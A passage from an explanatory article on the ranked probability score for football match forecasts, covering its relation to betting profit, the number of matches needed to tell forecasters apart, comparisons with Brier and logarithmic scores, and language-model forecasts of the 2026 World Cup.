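The RPS figures, which cover only matches from 2014/15 onwards, show no clear pattern. The Scottish fourth tier had the worst average RPS of all 52 leagues in the study but one of the best returns. When Constantinou ordered 143 league seasons by RPS, the trend line for returns rose from about −2.5% in the most predictable seasons to 4% in the least predictable.

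This is weaker evidence against the RPS than it looks. A league's average RPS depends mainly on how one-sided its matches are, so comparing leagues does not test whether better forecasts of the same matches earn more. The returns are also very noisy. Even if all the winning bets in the Scottish fourth tier had paid the same odds, the standard error of the return there would be about 11 percentage points. In the Premier League, the yearly return ranged from −6.4% to 38%. Constantinou also chose the eight-point threshold because it gave the highest profit on these bets, so the results overstate how profitable the model is.

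A better test scores two sets of forecasts on the same matches, as *A Probabilistic Model for Predicting Shot Success in Football* (Wheatcroft and Sienkiewicz, 2021) did with 62,218 forecasts from 22 leagues. Both sets started from predicted numbers of shots. One assumed that every team scores from the same share of its shots, and the other estimated that share for each match. Estimating the share for each match improved both the RPS and the logarithmic score, but betting profit fell slightly with both level stakes and the Kelly method.

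Wheatcroft and Sienkiewicz explain that a better forecast helps a bettor only if it changes a decision. Suppose a result has a true probability of 0.50 and an odds-implied probability of 0.55. Improving the forecast from 0.40 to 0.48 lowers the expected RPS by 0.0048, but the bettor doesn't bet in either case. Now suppose another match has the same true probability but an implied probability of 0.51. If the forecast rises from 0.50 to 0.52, the RPS worsens by only 0.0002, but the bettor now makes a bet that loses 2% on average. Together, the two changes improve the score and reduce the profit. Wheatcroft and Sienkiewicz do not regard this as a criticism of scoring rules. In the same study, forecasts of whether a match would have more than 2.5 goals improved in both skill and betting returns, although they still made a small loss without the bookmaker's odds as an input.

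The same forecasts can make or lose money depending only on the staking method. The shot model of Mendes-Neves and colleagues had an RPS of 0.201, worse than the bookmakers' score of about 0.198. Betting one unit whenever the bookmaker's odds were higher than the model's lost 0.8%. Staking an amount equal to the model's probability, which puts less money on long shots, made 1.1%. Both results were better than the 5.6% an indiscriminate bettor would lose to the bookmaker's margin.

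Profit is an unreliable guide to accuracy for other reasons too. *Not feeling the buzz* (2023), which corrects an earlier study of online betting, warns that a few outlying odds can produce most of a simulated return, and that even respected public databases contain errors. It also points out that a bettor with no forecasting skill can profit by finding odds well above the average across bookmakers. This concern applies to the work of Constantinou and to that of Wheatcroft and Sienkiewicz, because both used the highest odds available. Constantinou recommends reporting accuracy and profit together, because profit also depends on the choice of bookmaker, the margin and the betting strategy.

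A good RPS may also be a poor guide to bets in other markets. *Investigating the efficiency of the Asian handicap football betting market* (2020) scored forecasts for 13 Premier League seasons. It used the RPS for the three results and the simple Brier score for Asian handicap bets, in which one side starts with an imaginary lead or deficit in goals. The RPS averaged 0.195, and the Brier score averaged 0.248, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. In 2016/17 the RPS was better than average at 0.191, but the Brier score was the worst of the 13 seasons.

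*Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* proposes a more direct test of whether a model could help a bettor. The test multiplies the model's probabilities, raised to a power w, by the market's, raised to the power 1 − w, and rescales the products to add up to 1. The value of w that works best on earlier matches measures how much the model adds to the odds. The goals model had an average RPS of 0.1972 over 2,660 Serie A matches, against 0.1905 for the market, and its best w was zero.

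A second model, based on shots on target, had a worse RPS of 0.2001, but it received a weight of 0.35 when combined with the goals model, so it contained information that the goals model lacked. Like the goals model, it received zero weight when combined with the market. The study did not test models with inside knowledge of injuries, training or tactics, and suggests that any remaining advantage over the closing odds most likely comes from such knowledge.

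## How many matches it takes to tell a better forecaster from a worse one

A forecaster who states the true probabilities of a home win, draw and away win (0.45, 0.27 and 0.28) has an expected RPS of 0.2246. The score for a single match is 0.190 after a home win, 0.140 after a draw and 0.360 after an away win. The standard deviation of these scores, or their typical distance from the average, is 0.087.

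Averaging over more matches reduces the noise slowly, because the standard deviation of an average (its standard error) is the single-match standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of matches. The table gives the standard error for a perfect forecaster when every match has these probabilities.

| Matches | Standard error | Range containing 95% of averages |
|---|---|---|
| 206 | 0.0061 | 0.213 to 0.236 |
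| 380 | 0.0045 | 0.216 to 0.233 |
| 714 | 0.0033 | 0.218 to 0.231 |
| 2,660 | 0.0017 | 0.221 to 0.228 |

The 2017 competition that Hubáček and colleagues won had 206 matches, and a Premier League season has 380. On such matches, the uniform forecast has an expected RPS of 0.233. Over 206 of them, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities still averages a worse score than 0.233 about one time in eleven.

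### Scoring both forecasters on the same matches

Most of this noise comes from the results, so two forecasters who cover the same matches share it. Suppose a second forecaster states (0.50, 0.27, 0.23) when the true probabilities are still (0.45, 0.27, 0.28). Their RPS is better than the first's by 0.039 after a home win, and worse by 0.011 after a draw and 0.061 after an away win. On average it is worse by 0.0025, and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.042.

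If the two forecasters covered separate sets of matches, the standard deviation of the difference between one score from each would be 0.149. Showing the same gap as clearly would then take about 13 times as many matches as when both forecast the same ones, even if all the matches had the same true probabilities. Real sets of fixtures also differ in how one-sided they are, which adds a bias that more matches don't remove.

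A comparison of two forecasters should use the difference between their scores in each match. The paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the average difference by resampling the matches. From 2,660 matches, the analyst draws 2,660 at random, allowing repeats, and averages the score differences. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages form a 95% confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

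The Serie A study *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* shows how much pairing helps. The separate 95% intervals for the average RPS are 0.1856 to 0.1957 for the bookmaker's closing odds and 0.1921 to 0.2024 for the goals model. Although these overlap, the paired interval for the difference is 0.0046 to 0.0088, well above zero, so the two forecasters can still be told apart.

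That interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.055 for the difference in a single match, so the standard error over a 380-match season is about 0.0028. The odds had the better RPS in all seven test seasons, by between 0.0044 and 0.0101, which is no more variation than chance would produce. Over 206 matches, a gap of this size would put the odds ahead about 96% of the time, but a standard test at the 5% level would detect it only about 40% of the time.

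The Diebold–Mariano test, proposed in 1995, uses the same match-by-match differences. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes it for proper scoring rules. The test statistic is the average difference divided by an estimate of its standard error. If each difference is the first forecaster's score minus the second's, a negative statistic favours the first. If the two forecasters have equal expected scores, the statistic approximately follows the standard normal distribution over many matches, so it falls outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) describes the test as an adapted Student's t-test and notes that it works with any scoring rule.

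The adaptation is for observations that are not independent. Errors in daily earthquake or weather forecasts tend to persist from one day to the next, so a thousand days contain less information than a thousand unrelated events. Football forecasts can be dependent too. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* scores a forecast for every minute of each match, and all the forecasts for one match share the same final result. Its bootstrap therefore resamples whole matches, 10,000 times, instead of single minutes.

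### The same gap with different evidence

In *Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions*, Csurilla and Csató (2026) compared forecasts of 600 Champions League and Europa League matches based on Elo ratings, which summarise a club's past results, with forecasts based on squad values estimated by the website Transfermarkt. They also tried a joint model with both inputs and a simple average of the two separate forecasts. Their tests grouped matches between the same two clubs in the same season and competition, because the two legs of a tie are not independent.

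| Compared with the Elo forecast | Difference in average RPS | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfermarkt | −0.0020 | 0.0030 | 0.51 |
| Joint model | −0.0019 | 0.0008 | 0.012 |
| Average of the two forecasts | −0.0030 | 0.0015 | 0.045 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two forecasts were equally good. Transfermarkt and the joint model lead Elo by almost the same amount, but only the joint model's lead is statistically significant. The joint model includes the Elo ratings, so its forecasts stay close to Elo's and the difference between their scores varies little from match to match. The Transfermarkt forecasts often disagree with Elo's, so the difference varies more, and it would take about 5,300 matches for a gap of 0.0020 to become significant.

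These p-values need some caution. Csurilla and Csató ran eight such comparisons, and eight independent tests of equally good forecasts would produce at least one false positive about a third of the time. The order also changed between seasons, with the joint model having the best RPS in 2023/24 and Transfermarkt in 2024/25. The simple average was best over the two seasons combined, but not in either one alone.

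*Evaluating probability forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) gives a theoretical basis for confidence intervals on the difference between two forecasters' average scores. The theory does not assume that either forecaster is correct, and it allows forecasters to learn from earlier results. The noise in the difference depends on the true probabilities, which are unknown. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, it depends on p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4, so using 1/4 in its place gives an interval that is, if anything, too wide.

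### Why small errors are hard to detect

The expected gap in RPS between a perfect forecaster and an imperfect one grows with the square of the error, while the standard deviation of the difference grows in proportion to the error. Halving the error therefore quarters the expected gap but only halves the standard deviation, so it takes four times as many matches to tell the two apart. The table gives the number of matches needed for a perfect forecaster to have a 95% chance of the better average RPS when the true probabilities are (0.45, 0.27, 0.28) and the other forecaster moves some probability from the away win to the home win.

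| Probability moved | Expected gap in RPS | Standard deviation of the difference | Matches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.0004 | 0.017 | 4,700 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 0.042 | 760 |
| 10 points | 0.0100 | 0.084 | 190 |

An error of two percentage points takes more than twelve Premier League seasons to show up this reliably. To finish ahead by a margin that is significant at the 5% level four times out of five, the perfect forecaster needs almost three times as many matches as the table lists.

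Niall MacKay's *Who has the best probabilities?* turns this into a rule of thumb for yes-or-no questions and the simple Brier score. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 0.1, the standard deviation of the difference between their average scores over 100 questions is at most 0.01, so a gap above 0.02 is good evidence that one is better. MacKay applies a similar margin to a contest his mathematics department ran on the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup. He won by 0.002 over a colleague who had been submitting the bookmakers' probabilities, and concludes that he probably got lucky.

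Luck matters even more when many people compete. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated contests of 100 yes-or-no questions scored by squared error. When a contestant whose probabilities were typically off by 10 percentage points faced one who was typically off by 15, the more accurate one won 78% of the time. But in a field of 300, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 points, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won.

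The best contestants all gave nearly the same probabilities and so got nearly the same score. Those a little further from the truth varied more, and in a large group some of them happened to err in the direction of the actual results and outscored the best. This effect was weaker when nobody was close to the truth, with typical errors of 15 to 45 points, and better forecasters then won more often. It is also weaker when contestants make similar errors. Aldous assumes that their errors are independent, but real forecasters who rely on the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes.

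### Wheatcroft's two experiments

A scoring rule that needs fewer matches to identify the better forecaster uses the results more efficiently. Wheatcroft compared the RPS, the three-way Brier score and the logarithmic score in this respect, using a hypothetical forecaster who knows the true probabilities. All three rules are strictly proper, so they favour this forecaster in the long run. He therefore measured how often each did so after a limited number of matches.

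The first experiment used the five pairs of forecasts from Constantinou and Fenton's benchmark matches. For each simulated match, a coin toss decided which forecast in the pair gave the true probabilities, and the result was drawn at random using those probabilities. The perfect forecaster always gave the true probabilities and the imperfect forecaster always gave the other forecast. A scoring rule succeeded if it gave the perfect forecaster the better average score after a given number of matches.

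The logarithmic score did best overall. On match 5, (0.57, 0.33, 0.1) against (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), it beat the other two scores for almost every number of matches, and those two performed about equally. On match 2 the differences were small. On match 3 the logarithmic score was ahead once more than three matches were used. On match 4, (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) against (0.6, 0.15, 0.25), the RPS was clearly worse than both other scores except when only a handful of matches were used, and it improved much more slowly as matches were added.

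In Match 1, one forecast is certain of a home win, and the other gives a 90% chance of a home win and a 10% chance of a draw. Only a draw separates the two forecasters decisively, and each simulated match has a 5% chance of ending in one. Home wins can offset a draw under the RPS and the Brier score, but not under the logarithmic score. As a result, the RPS and the Brier score were sometimes less likely to identify the perfect forecaster after more matches than after fewer.

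The second experiment used a wide range of realistic matches. Wheatcroft converted the odds on more than 30,000 matches in the top five English leagues into probabilities. He picked one set of probabilities at random to be the truth and simulated a result from it. The imperfect forecast was another set, chosen at random from those whose average absolute difference from the truth, over the three probabilities, was below a limit of 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 or 0.1.

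At the two strictest limits, the logarithmic score picked the perfect forecaster most often, followed by the Brier score and then the RPS, and the gaps were widest over large numbers of matches. At the two looser limits, the logarithmic score was still generally significantly better than the other two, which were about level. In the 2021 journal version, Wheatcroft again finds that the logarithmic score outperforms the Brier score and the RPS.

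Forecasts at the strictest limit are extremely similar, such as (0.45, 0.27, 0.28) and (0.46, 0.265, 0.275). If the first gives the true probabilities, a forecaster who uses it needs about 29,000 matches for a 95% chance of a better average RPS than one who uses the second, and about 27,000 for a better logarithmic score. The Premier League would take more than 70 seasons to play either number, so the difference between the rules at this level has little practical importance.

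### Why the logarithmic score won

The logarithmic score was almost certain to do best in the first experiment, because the forecaster with the better average logarithmic score always has the higher likelihood. A forecaster's likelihood is the product of the probabilities they gave to the actual results, which is how probable those results would be if the forecaster were right. When exactly one of two forecasters is right, and each was equally likely to be the right one, choosing the one with the higher likelihood gives the best possible chance of a correct choice. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistical testing, so no other scoring rule can do better, apart from how it treats ties. The same reasoning holds approximately for the second experiment, where the true and false forecasts come from the same collection.

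The experiments can show how much the other rules lose. This depends on a signal-to-noise ratio, the perfect forecaster's average lead per match divided by the standard deviation of that lead. The number of matches needed is inversely proportional to the square of this ratio. The next table gives the number needed for a 95% chance of picking the perfect forecaster under the first experiment's coin-toss design. It leaves out match 1, where the infinite logarithmic penalty makes the calculation meaningless, and adds two other pairs.

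| Pair of forecasts | RPS | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match 2: (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Match 3: (0.35, 0.3, 0.35) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| Match 4: (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) and (0.6, 0.15, 0.25) | 170 | 106 | 106 |
| Match 5: (0.57, 0.33, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 85 | 88 | 79 |
| (0.50, 0.27, 0.23) and (0.40, 0.27, 0.33) | 187 | 187 | 184 |
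| (0.45, 0.27, 0.28) and (0.50, 0.17, 0.33) | 183 | 183 | 181 |

These figures agree with Wheatcroft's simulations, including the near tie between the Brier score and the RPS on match 5. Match 4 stands out as the only pair on which the RPS is much worse. The reason is visible in how far each rule puts the first forecast ahead of the second after each result:

| Result | Probability under the first forecast | Probability under the second forecast | Lead in RPS | Lead in Brier score | Lead in logarithmic score |
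|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0.60 | 0.60 | +0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Draw | 0.25 | 0.15 | +0.02 | +0.20 | +0.74 |
| Away win | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.08 | −0.20 | −0.74 |

Both forecasts give a home win the same probability, and they get the same Brier and logarithmic scores when one happens. The RPS gives the first forecast a better score after every home win. This helps the perfect forecaster when the first forecast is true and hurts them by the same amount when the second is true. The effect cancels out on average, but it adds noise in the 60% of matches that end in home wins.

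A draw is as strong evidence for one forecast as an away win is for the other, since each is five-thirds as likely under the forecast it favours. But the difference between the two forecasts' RPS is four times as large after an away win as after a draw. This uneven weighting adds more to the number of matches the RPS needs than the home wins do. Even if the RPS ignored home wins, it would need almost 1.4 times as many matches as the Brier score.

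With both effects, the ratio of signal to noise is 0.126 for the RPS and 0.160 for the Brier score, so the RPS needs about 1.6 times as many matches as the Brier score. That factor is specific to the coin-toss design. It would be 1.3 if the first forecast were true in every match and 1.9 if the second were.

Ties explain why the RPS looked relatively good on match 4 over very few matches. After a single home win, the two forecasters have the same logarithmic score and the same Brier score, and a tie does not count as picking the perfect forecaster. If a coin toss settled ties, all three rules would pick the perfect forecaster 55% of the time after one match.

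The RPS needs no more matches than the Brier score when both forecasts give the draw the same probability, as in (0.50, 0.27, 0.23) and (0.40, 0.27, 0.33), because the difference in Brier score is then always twice the difference in RPS. More surprisingly, it also needs no more matches for the last pair in the first table, where the second forecast takes ten percentage points from the draw and gives half to each side. The difference in Brier score is then exactly six times the difference in RPS after any result, so the two rules always pick the same forecaster. The RPS penalises the error lightly, but the noise in the comparison is smaller in the same proportion.

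The RPS is therefore weak at detecting errors that confuse a draw with a win for one particular side, as in match 4. If one model is good at separating draws from away wins and another is not, the RPS may need noticeably more matches than the other scores to show the difference.

### When neither forecaster is perfect

Both experiments include a perfect forecaster, which is never available in real comparisons. Wheatcroft acknowledges this limitation and leaves the choice between imperfect forecasters mostly to future work. He argues that the experiments still matter because a scoring rule that needs many matches to identify a perfect forecaster probably makes poor use of match results in general.

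That argument covers how many matches a rule needs to rank the better forecaster first, but when both forecasters are imperfect, different rules can favour different forecasters. In the earlier example, the true probabilities are (0.45, 0.27, 0.28). Suppose forecaster X states (0.50, 0.17, 0.33), which underrates the draw, and forecaster Y states (0.39, 0.27, 0.34), which underrates the home side. The logarithmic score favours Y, and after about 500 matches it has a 95% chance of ranking Y first. The RPS favours X, but by such a small margin that it needs about 7,400 matches for a 95% chance of ranking X first. After 500 matches, it ranks Y first about a third of the time.

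With more matches, the RPS and the logarithmic score are more likely to disagree. Someone betting on draws is better off with Y, but the RPS would rank the wrong forecaster higher more often with 7,400 matches than with 500. The same would happen to someone who used the logarithmic score to choose a forecaster for simulating a league table.

The experiments also choose each imperfect forecast separately for every match, so the errors have little consistent direction. Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, for example by underrating draws all season. The calculations above suggest that the RPS is at a disadvantage in comparing such a model with a better one for some repeated mistakes but not for others.

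## How football researchers use the score

Constantinou and Fenton looked for every published study that had graded probabilistic football forecasts with an explicit scoring rule. They found nine, none of which used the RPS. The earliest was Dixon and Coles's 1997 paper on a model of goals, and the latest was Hvattum and Arntzen's 2010 study of Elo ratings. Fenton co-authored one of them. All nine used a form of the logarithmic score, and three also used the Brier score or counted correct picks.

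Four other studies used different measures, such as the error in a team's points total or in the final league table. Constantinou and Fenton set these measures aside because they cannot be used to score a forecast of a single match.

They concluded that the findings of all the earlier studies were in doubt. However, they did not rescore any of the old forecasts, so they did not show that the RPS would have changed any of the findings. Later papers give a better idea of how much the choice of score matters, because many report several scores for the same matches.

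### Comparing models

The simplest use of the RPS is to rank models. Hubáček rebuilt nine published models and scored their forecasts for 91,155 league matches played after July 2010. Four are goals models, which estimate how many goals each side will score. The other five are rating systems, which adjust each team's rating after every match and use a regression to turn the ratings into probabilities. The logarithmic scores below use natural logarithms.

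| Model | Type | RPS | Logarithmic score | Correct picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berrar ratings | Ratings | 0.2101 | 1.0246 | 48.54% |
| Bivariate Poisson | Goals | 0.2103 | 1.0251 | 48.58% |
| Double Poisson | Goals | 0.2103 | 1.0254 | 48.57% |
| Double Weibull | Goals | 0.2103 | 1.0255 | 48.60% |
| Pi-ratings | Ratings | 0.2103 | 1.0258 | 48.56% |
| Bivariate Weibull | Goals | 0.2105 | 1.0260 | 48.60% |
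| Elo | Ratings | 0.2105 | 1.0263 | 48.49% |
| Steph ratings | Ratings | 0.2114 | 1.0291 | 48.26% |
| Gaussian-OD | Ratings | 0.2134 | 1.0347 | 47.84% |

The RPS and the logarithmic score rank the models in the same order, apart from ties in the rounded RPS. Counting correct picks gives a different order, with the two Weibull models first, although one of them is only sixth on the logarithmic score. The differences between models are tiny under every measure. The Berrar ratings beat the double Poisson model by 0.0002 in RPS, and a perfect forecaster would lose the same amount by moving 1.4 percentage points of probability from one team's win to the other's in every match.

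Hubáček also split the season into ten parts and found that the goals models did worse than the rating systems in the first third but were generally better in the second half. He suggests that ratings adapt faster to changes in the teams.

These figures are comparable because all nine models forecast the same matches. In their survey, Bunker and colleagues rank results from different studies in one table by RPS, and the double Poisson model (0.2082) ranks above the Berrar ratings (0.2101). The double Poisson figure comes from an earlier study of the 2000/01 to 2005/06 seasons, and the Berrar figure comes from Hubáček's 91,155 later matches. On those later matches, the Berrar ratings were slightly better than the double Poisson model.

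A model's average RPS can also change a great deal from one set of matches to another. *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide* (Shelopugin and Sirotkin, 2026) tested a rating system that tracks how uncertain each rating is. The system's average RPS was 0.2035 on 311,152 club matches and 0.1636 on 3,637 matches between national teams. The four comparison models, including a plain Elo system, also scored much better on the national-team matches, so those matches were easier to forecast.

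### Choosing settings

Most models have a few settings that the ordinary fitting procedure cannot choose. A goals model usually gives old matches less weight, multiplying each match's contribution by e^(−ξt), where t is its age in days and ξ is the decay rate. Fitting maximises the weighted sum of the log probabilities the model gives to past scores. The decay rate cannot be chosen by maximising the same sum, because every log probability is negative, and a very high decay rate would bring the sum close to its upper limit of zero by giving past matches almost no weight.

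Researchers usually try several values of ξ and choose the one that best forecasts matches not used to fit the model. The Serie A study *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* used the RPS to compare the values. The best was 0.002 per day, which halves a match's weight every 347 days.

The study's rate is almost the same as the one Dixon and Coles reported, though the study describes it as much slower. Dixon and Coles reported 0.0065, but they measured time in half-weeks, so their rate is about 0.0019 per day. Hubáček also found that 0.002 worked best on a much larger set of leagues, and cites two other studies that found 0.002 and 0.0019.

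Shelopugin and Sirotkin did the same kind of search with the logarithmic score. They used 90,979 matches kept out of the main fit to choose the setting that corrects a goals model's probabilities for low scorelines. The Serie A study used likelihood for the team ratings, the RPS for the decay rate, and the logarithmic score for the model's weight when combined with the odds.

### Training a model on the score

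A model can also be trained to minimise the RPS directly. Since the RPS and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper, training on either will lead to the true probabilities if the model is flexible enough and has unlimited data. The choice of score affects how the model learns from each match.

Many models produce one raw number for each result, exponentiate the three numbers, and divide each exponential by their sum to get probabilities. Training then moves each raw number a little in the direction that would have improved the score. The table shows how much each score changes the three raw numbers after an away win.

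| Forecast | Score | Home win | Draw | Away win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Logarithmic | −0.60 | −0.30 | +0.90 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | RPS | −0.20 | +0.08 | +0.12 |
| (0.9, 0.09, 0.01) | Logarithmic | −0.90 | −0.09 | +0.99 |
| (0.9, 0.09, 0.01) | RPS | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.02 |

The logarithmic score raises only the probability of an away win, while the RPS also raises that of a draw, because it gives credit for probability close to the actual result. Only the relative sizes of the RPS pushes matter, since a larger step size can make up for their overall size. After the bigger surprise, in the last two rows, the logarithmic score pushes harder, while the RPS pushes less hard and mostly toward the draw. A model trained on the RPS is therefore slower to learn from a confident forecast that turned out badly wrong.

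These differences balance out over many matches if the forecasts are right. If the forecast and the true probabilities are both (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the average gradient for each raw number is zero under both scores.

When a model cannot reach the true probabilities, training it on the RPS gives different forecasts from training it on the logarithmic score. Suppose the true probabilities of a home win, draw and away win are (0.80, 0.13, 0.07), but a flaw in the model fixes its draw probability at 0.08. The model must then add the other five percentage points to the home and away wins. Training on the RPS splits them equally and gives (0.825, 0.08, 0.095). Training on the logarithmic score splits them in proportion to the true probabilities and gives (0.846, 0.08, 0.074). The RPS model overstates the probability of an away win by more than a third, compared with about 6% for the logarithmic model,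 but its home win probability is closer to the true one.

Researchers usually apply the RPS after training a model. The four goals models in Hubáček's comparison and the goals model in the Serie A study are all fitted by maximising a likelihood, which is the same as minimising a logarithmic score on exact scorelines. Fitting to scorelines uses more information than the three-way RPS, because a 4–0 win is stronger evidence than a 1–0 win about how good the two sides are.

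Shelopugin and Sirotkin also fitted their ratings by the logarithmic score, but they weighted the matches to help compare leagues around the world. Matches in continental club competitions counted four times as much as domestic ones, and Club World Cup matches ten times as much, because only these show how strong one country's clubs are relative to another's. They then tested the model with every match weighted equally.

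### Comparing a model with the odds

*Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* began as a correction of its author's 2018 study, which used the bookmaker's odds as model inputs and then compared the models' accuracy with the bookmaker's. When a model starts with the market's forecast, coming close to the market's accuracy doesn't show that it adds any information. The models in the new study use only match statistics.

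The data cover 7,220 matches over nineteen seasons of Serie A. The author chose all the settings using 2,280 matches from 2013–14 to 2018–19, then scored the forecasts once on 2,660 matches from 2019–20 to 2025–26. The goals model follows Dixon and Coles. It gives each club an attack rating and a defence rating, gives the home side an advantage, and corrects the probabilities of 0–0, 1–0, 0–1 and 1–1. Every two weeks, the author refitted the model to past matches and forecast the next two weeks. The benchmark is the closing odds, with the margin removed by Shin's method.

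For each match, the base-rate forecast in the table gives the shares of home wins, draws and away wins up to that point. The last column is the three-way Brier score minus twice the RPS, which equals the squared error on the draw.

| Forecast | RPS | Logarithmic score | Brier score | Squared error on the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing odds | 0.1905 | 0.9620 | 0.5717 | 0.191 |
| Goals model | 0.1972 | 0.9858 | 0.5862 | 0.192 |
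| Base rate | 0.2318 | 1.0846 | 0.6574 | 0.194 |
| Uniform | 0.2340 | 1.0986 | 0.6667 | 0.199 |

All three scores give nearly the same result. The goals model achieves 84% of the odds' improvement over the base rate under the RPS, 83% under the Brier score and 81% under the logarithmic score.

The last column shows part of the reason. Compared with the base rate, the odds reduce the squared errors on home and away wins by 18%, but reduce the squared error on the draw by less than 2%. Because even the odds barely help to predict draws, the draw term is almost the same for every sensible forecast, so the Brier score and the RPS give similar comparisons between forecasts.

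When the goals model was mixed with the odds, its best weight was zero. This was not an accident of the fitting procedure, because the logarithmic score got steadily worse as the model's weight rose, in both the earlier seasons and the test seasons.

This test used only the logarithmic score. The combined forecast has the same RPS and Brier score as the odds only because the two forecasts are identical at zero weight. The study did not look for the weight that would give the best RPS.

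It did try negative weights, which push the odds-based probabilities away from the model's. The best weight in the earlier seasons was −0.225. In the test seasons, this weight improved the logarithmic score by 0.0006 and the RPS by 0.0002, but both improvements were well within the range of chance. The model's forecasts are less extreme than the market's, so moving the odds-based probabilities away from them makes those probabilities more confident. This fits another finding that the closing odds were slightly underconfident about home wins. The model's home-win probabilities were close to the actual frequencies, but the model was weak at distinguishing between matches.

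An RPS gap of 0.0067 is also small enough for a programming mistake to reverse. As a check, the code's auditors added a one-line error that gave the model results it should not have had. The model's RPS improved by 0.0123, and it appeared to beat the odds.

The closing odds include late team news, which the model lacks. The author acknowledges that some of the gap may come from this information rather than from a flaw in the model.

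These scores cannot be compared with scores from other matches. *From Score Matrices to Football-Aware Match-State Simulation* (2026), for example, reports a logarithmic score of 0.988 and a Brier score of 0.587 for forecasts of 150 Premier League matches, almost identical to those of the Serie A goals model. But its RPS is 0.209, which is 0.012 worse. Its squared error on the draw works out at 0.168, against 0.192 in Serie A, which suggests that only about a fifth of the 150 matches were drawn. The difference in RPS probably comes more from the number of draws than from the models.

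### Forecasts of the 2026 World Cup

Several studies tested large language models as forecasters on the 2026 World Cup. All 104 matches took place after the models had finished training, so the models could not have memorised the results. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) collected 8,736 forecasts by asking seven models for probabilities for every match at three times before kick-off, with and without web search, and with two kinds of prompt.

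Their main measure was the Brier score. Web search improved the models' average score from 0.535 to 0.512 for forecasts made a day before the match. They used the RPS only in an appendix, to compare the models with closing odds averaged over 15 to 25 bookmakers. For this comparison, the models made their forecasts about two hours before kick-off, with web search.

| Forecaster | RPS | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Correct picks |
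|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.150 | 0.497 | 0.842 | 63.5% |
| Closing odds | 0.150 | 0.498 | 0.844 | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.152 | 0.500 | 0.846 | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.153 | 0.506 | 0.859 | 63.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.153 | 0.511 | 0.865 | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.158 | 0.517 | 0.871 | 61.5% |
| Mistral Large | 0.159 | 0.518 | 0.875 | 65.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0.163 | 0.529 | 0.888 | 60.1% |

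The three probability scores give the same order, except where the rounded RPS values tie. Mistral Large had the most correct picks but was second from last on all three scores. Only Gemini scored better than the odds, and its lead was far too small to be significant.

Most teams play their World Cup matches on neutral ground, so "home" here often just means the team listed first, and the order of the teams doesn't affect the RPS.

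The odds averaged 0.150 at the World Cup and 0.1905 in Serie A. This does not mean that bookmakers are better at forecasting World Cups, because a field of 48 national teams produces many one-sided matches, which are easier to predict. A uniform forecast, which ignores any difference between the teams, would have scored about 0.231 at the World Cup and 0.234 in Serie A. The odds improved on that forecast by 35% at the World Cup and 19% in Serie A because knowledge of the teams was more useful at the World Cup.

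Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, tested four models on the same 104 matches and reported the Brier and logarithmic scores, but not the RPS. The market had the best Brier score, 0.4688, against 0.4705 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.4706 for Grok. On the logarithmic score, Grok (0.803) and Claude (0.806) were just ahead of the market (0.807). Gemini 3.1 Pro came last on both measures, although it came first in the other study.

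The two studies' scores are not comparable, although they cover the same fixtures. In one, the market's Brier score was 0.469 and its favourite was correct in 71 matches. In the other, the figures were 0.498 and 66. The studies collected odds differently, with Ding and colleagues using opening odds for the knockout rounds, but that is unlikely to explain five extra correct picks. A possible cause is how they recorded knockout matches that went to extra time. Schröder and colleagues count these as draws because they were level after 90 minutes. Ding and colleagues describe the same rule, but mention draws only for matches that ended in a penalty shoot-out. If Ding and colleagues recorded matches won in extra time as wins, their correct picks would include favourites that won only in extra time.

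*Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting* (2026) evaluated World Cup forecasts by scoring the models' three most likely exact scorelines for each match, with six points for an exact score, instead of probabilities for the three results. The RPS can't be calculated for such forecasts unless the forecaster also gives probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win. For the same reason, the study of 150 Premier League matches gives an RPS for only one of its three systems, as the other two only ranked scorelines.

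### Which scores researchers report together

Recent papers seldom rely on the RPS alone. The Serie A study, the Premier League study, Shelopugin and Sirotkin, and *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation* (2026) all report it with the Brier and logarithmic scores. Wheatcroft and Sienkiewicz used the RPS and the logarithmic score for match results, but replaced the RPS with the Brier score when forecasting whether a match would have more than 2.5 goals, which has only two possible outcomes.

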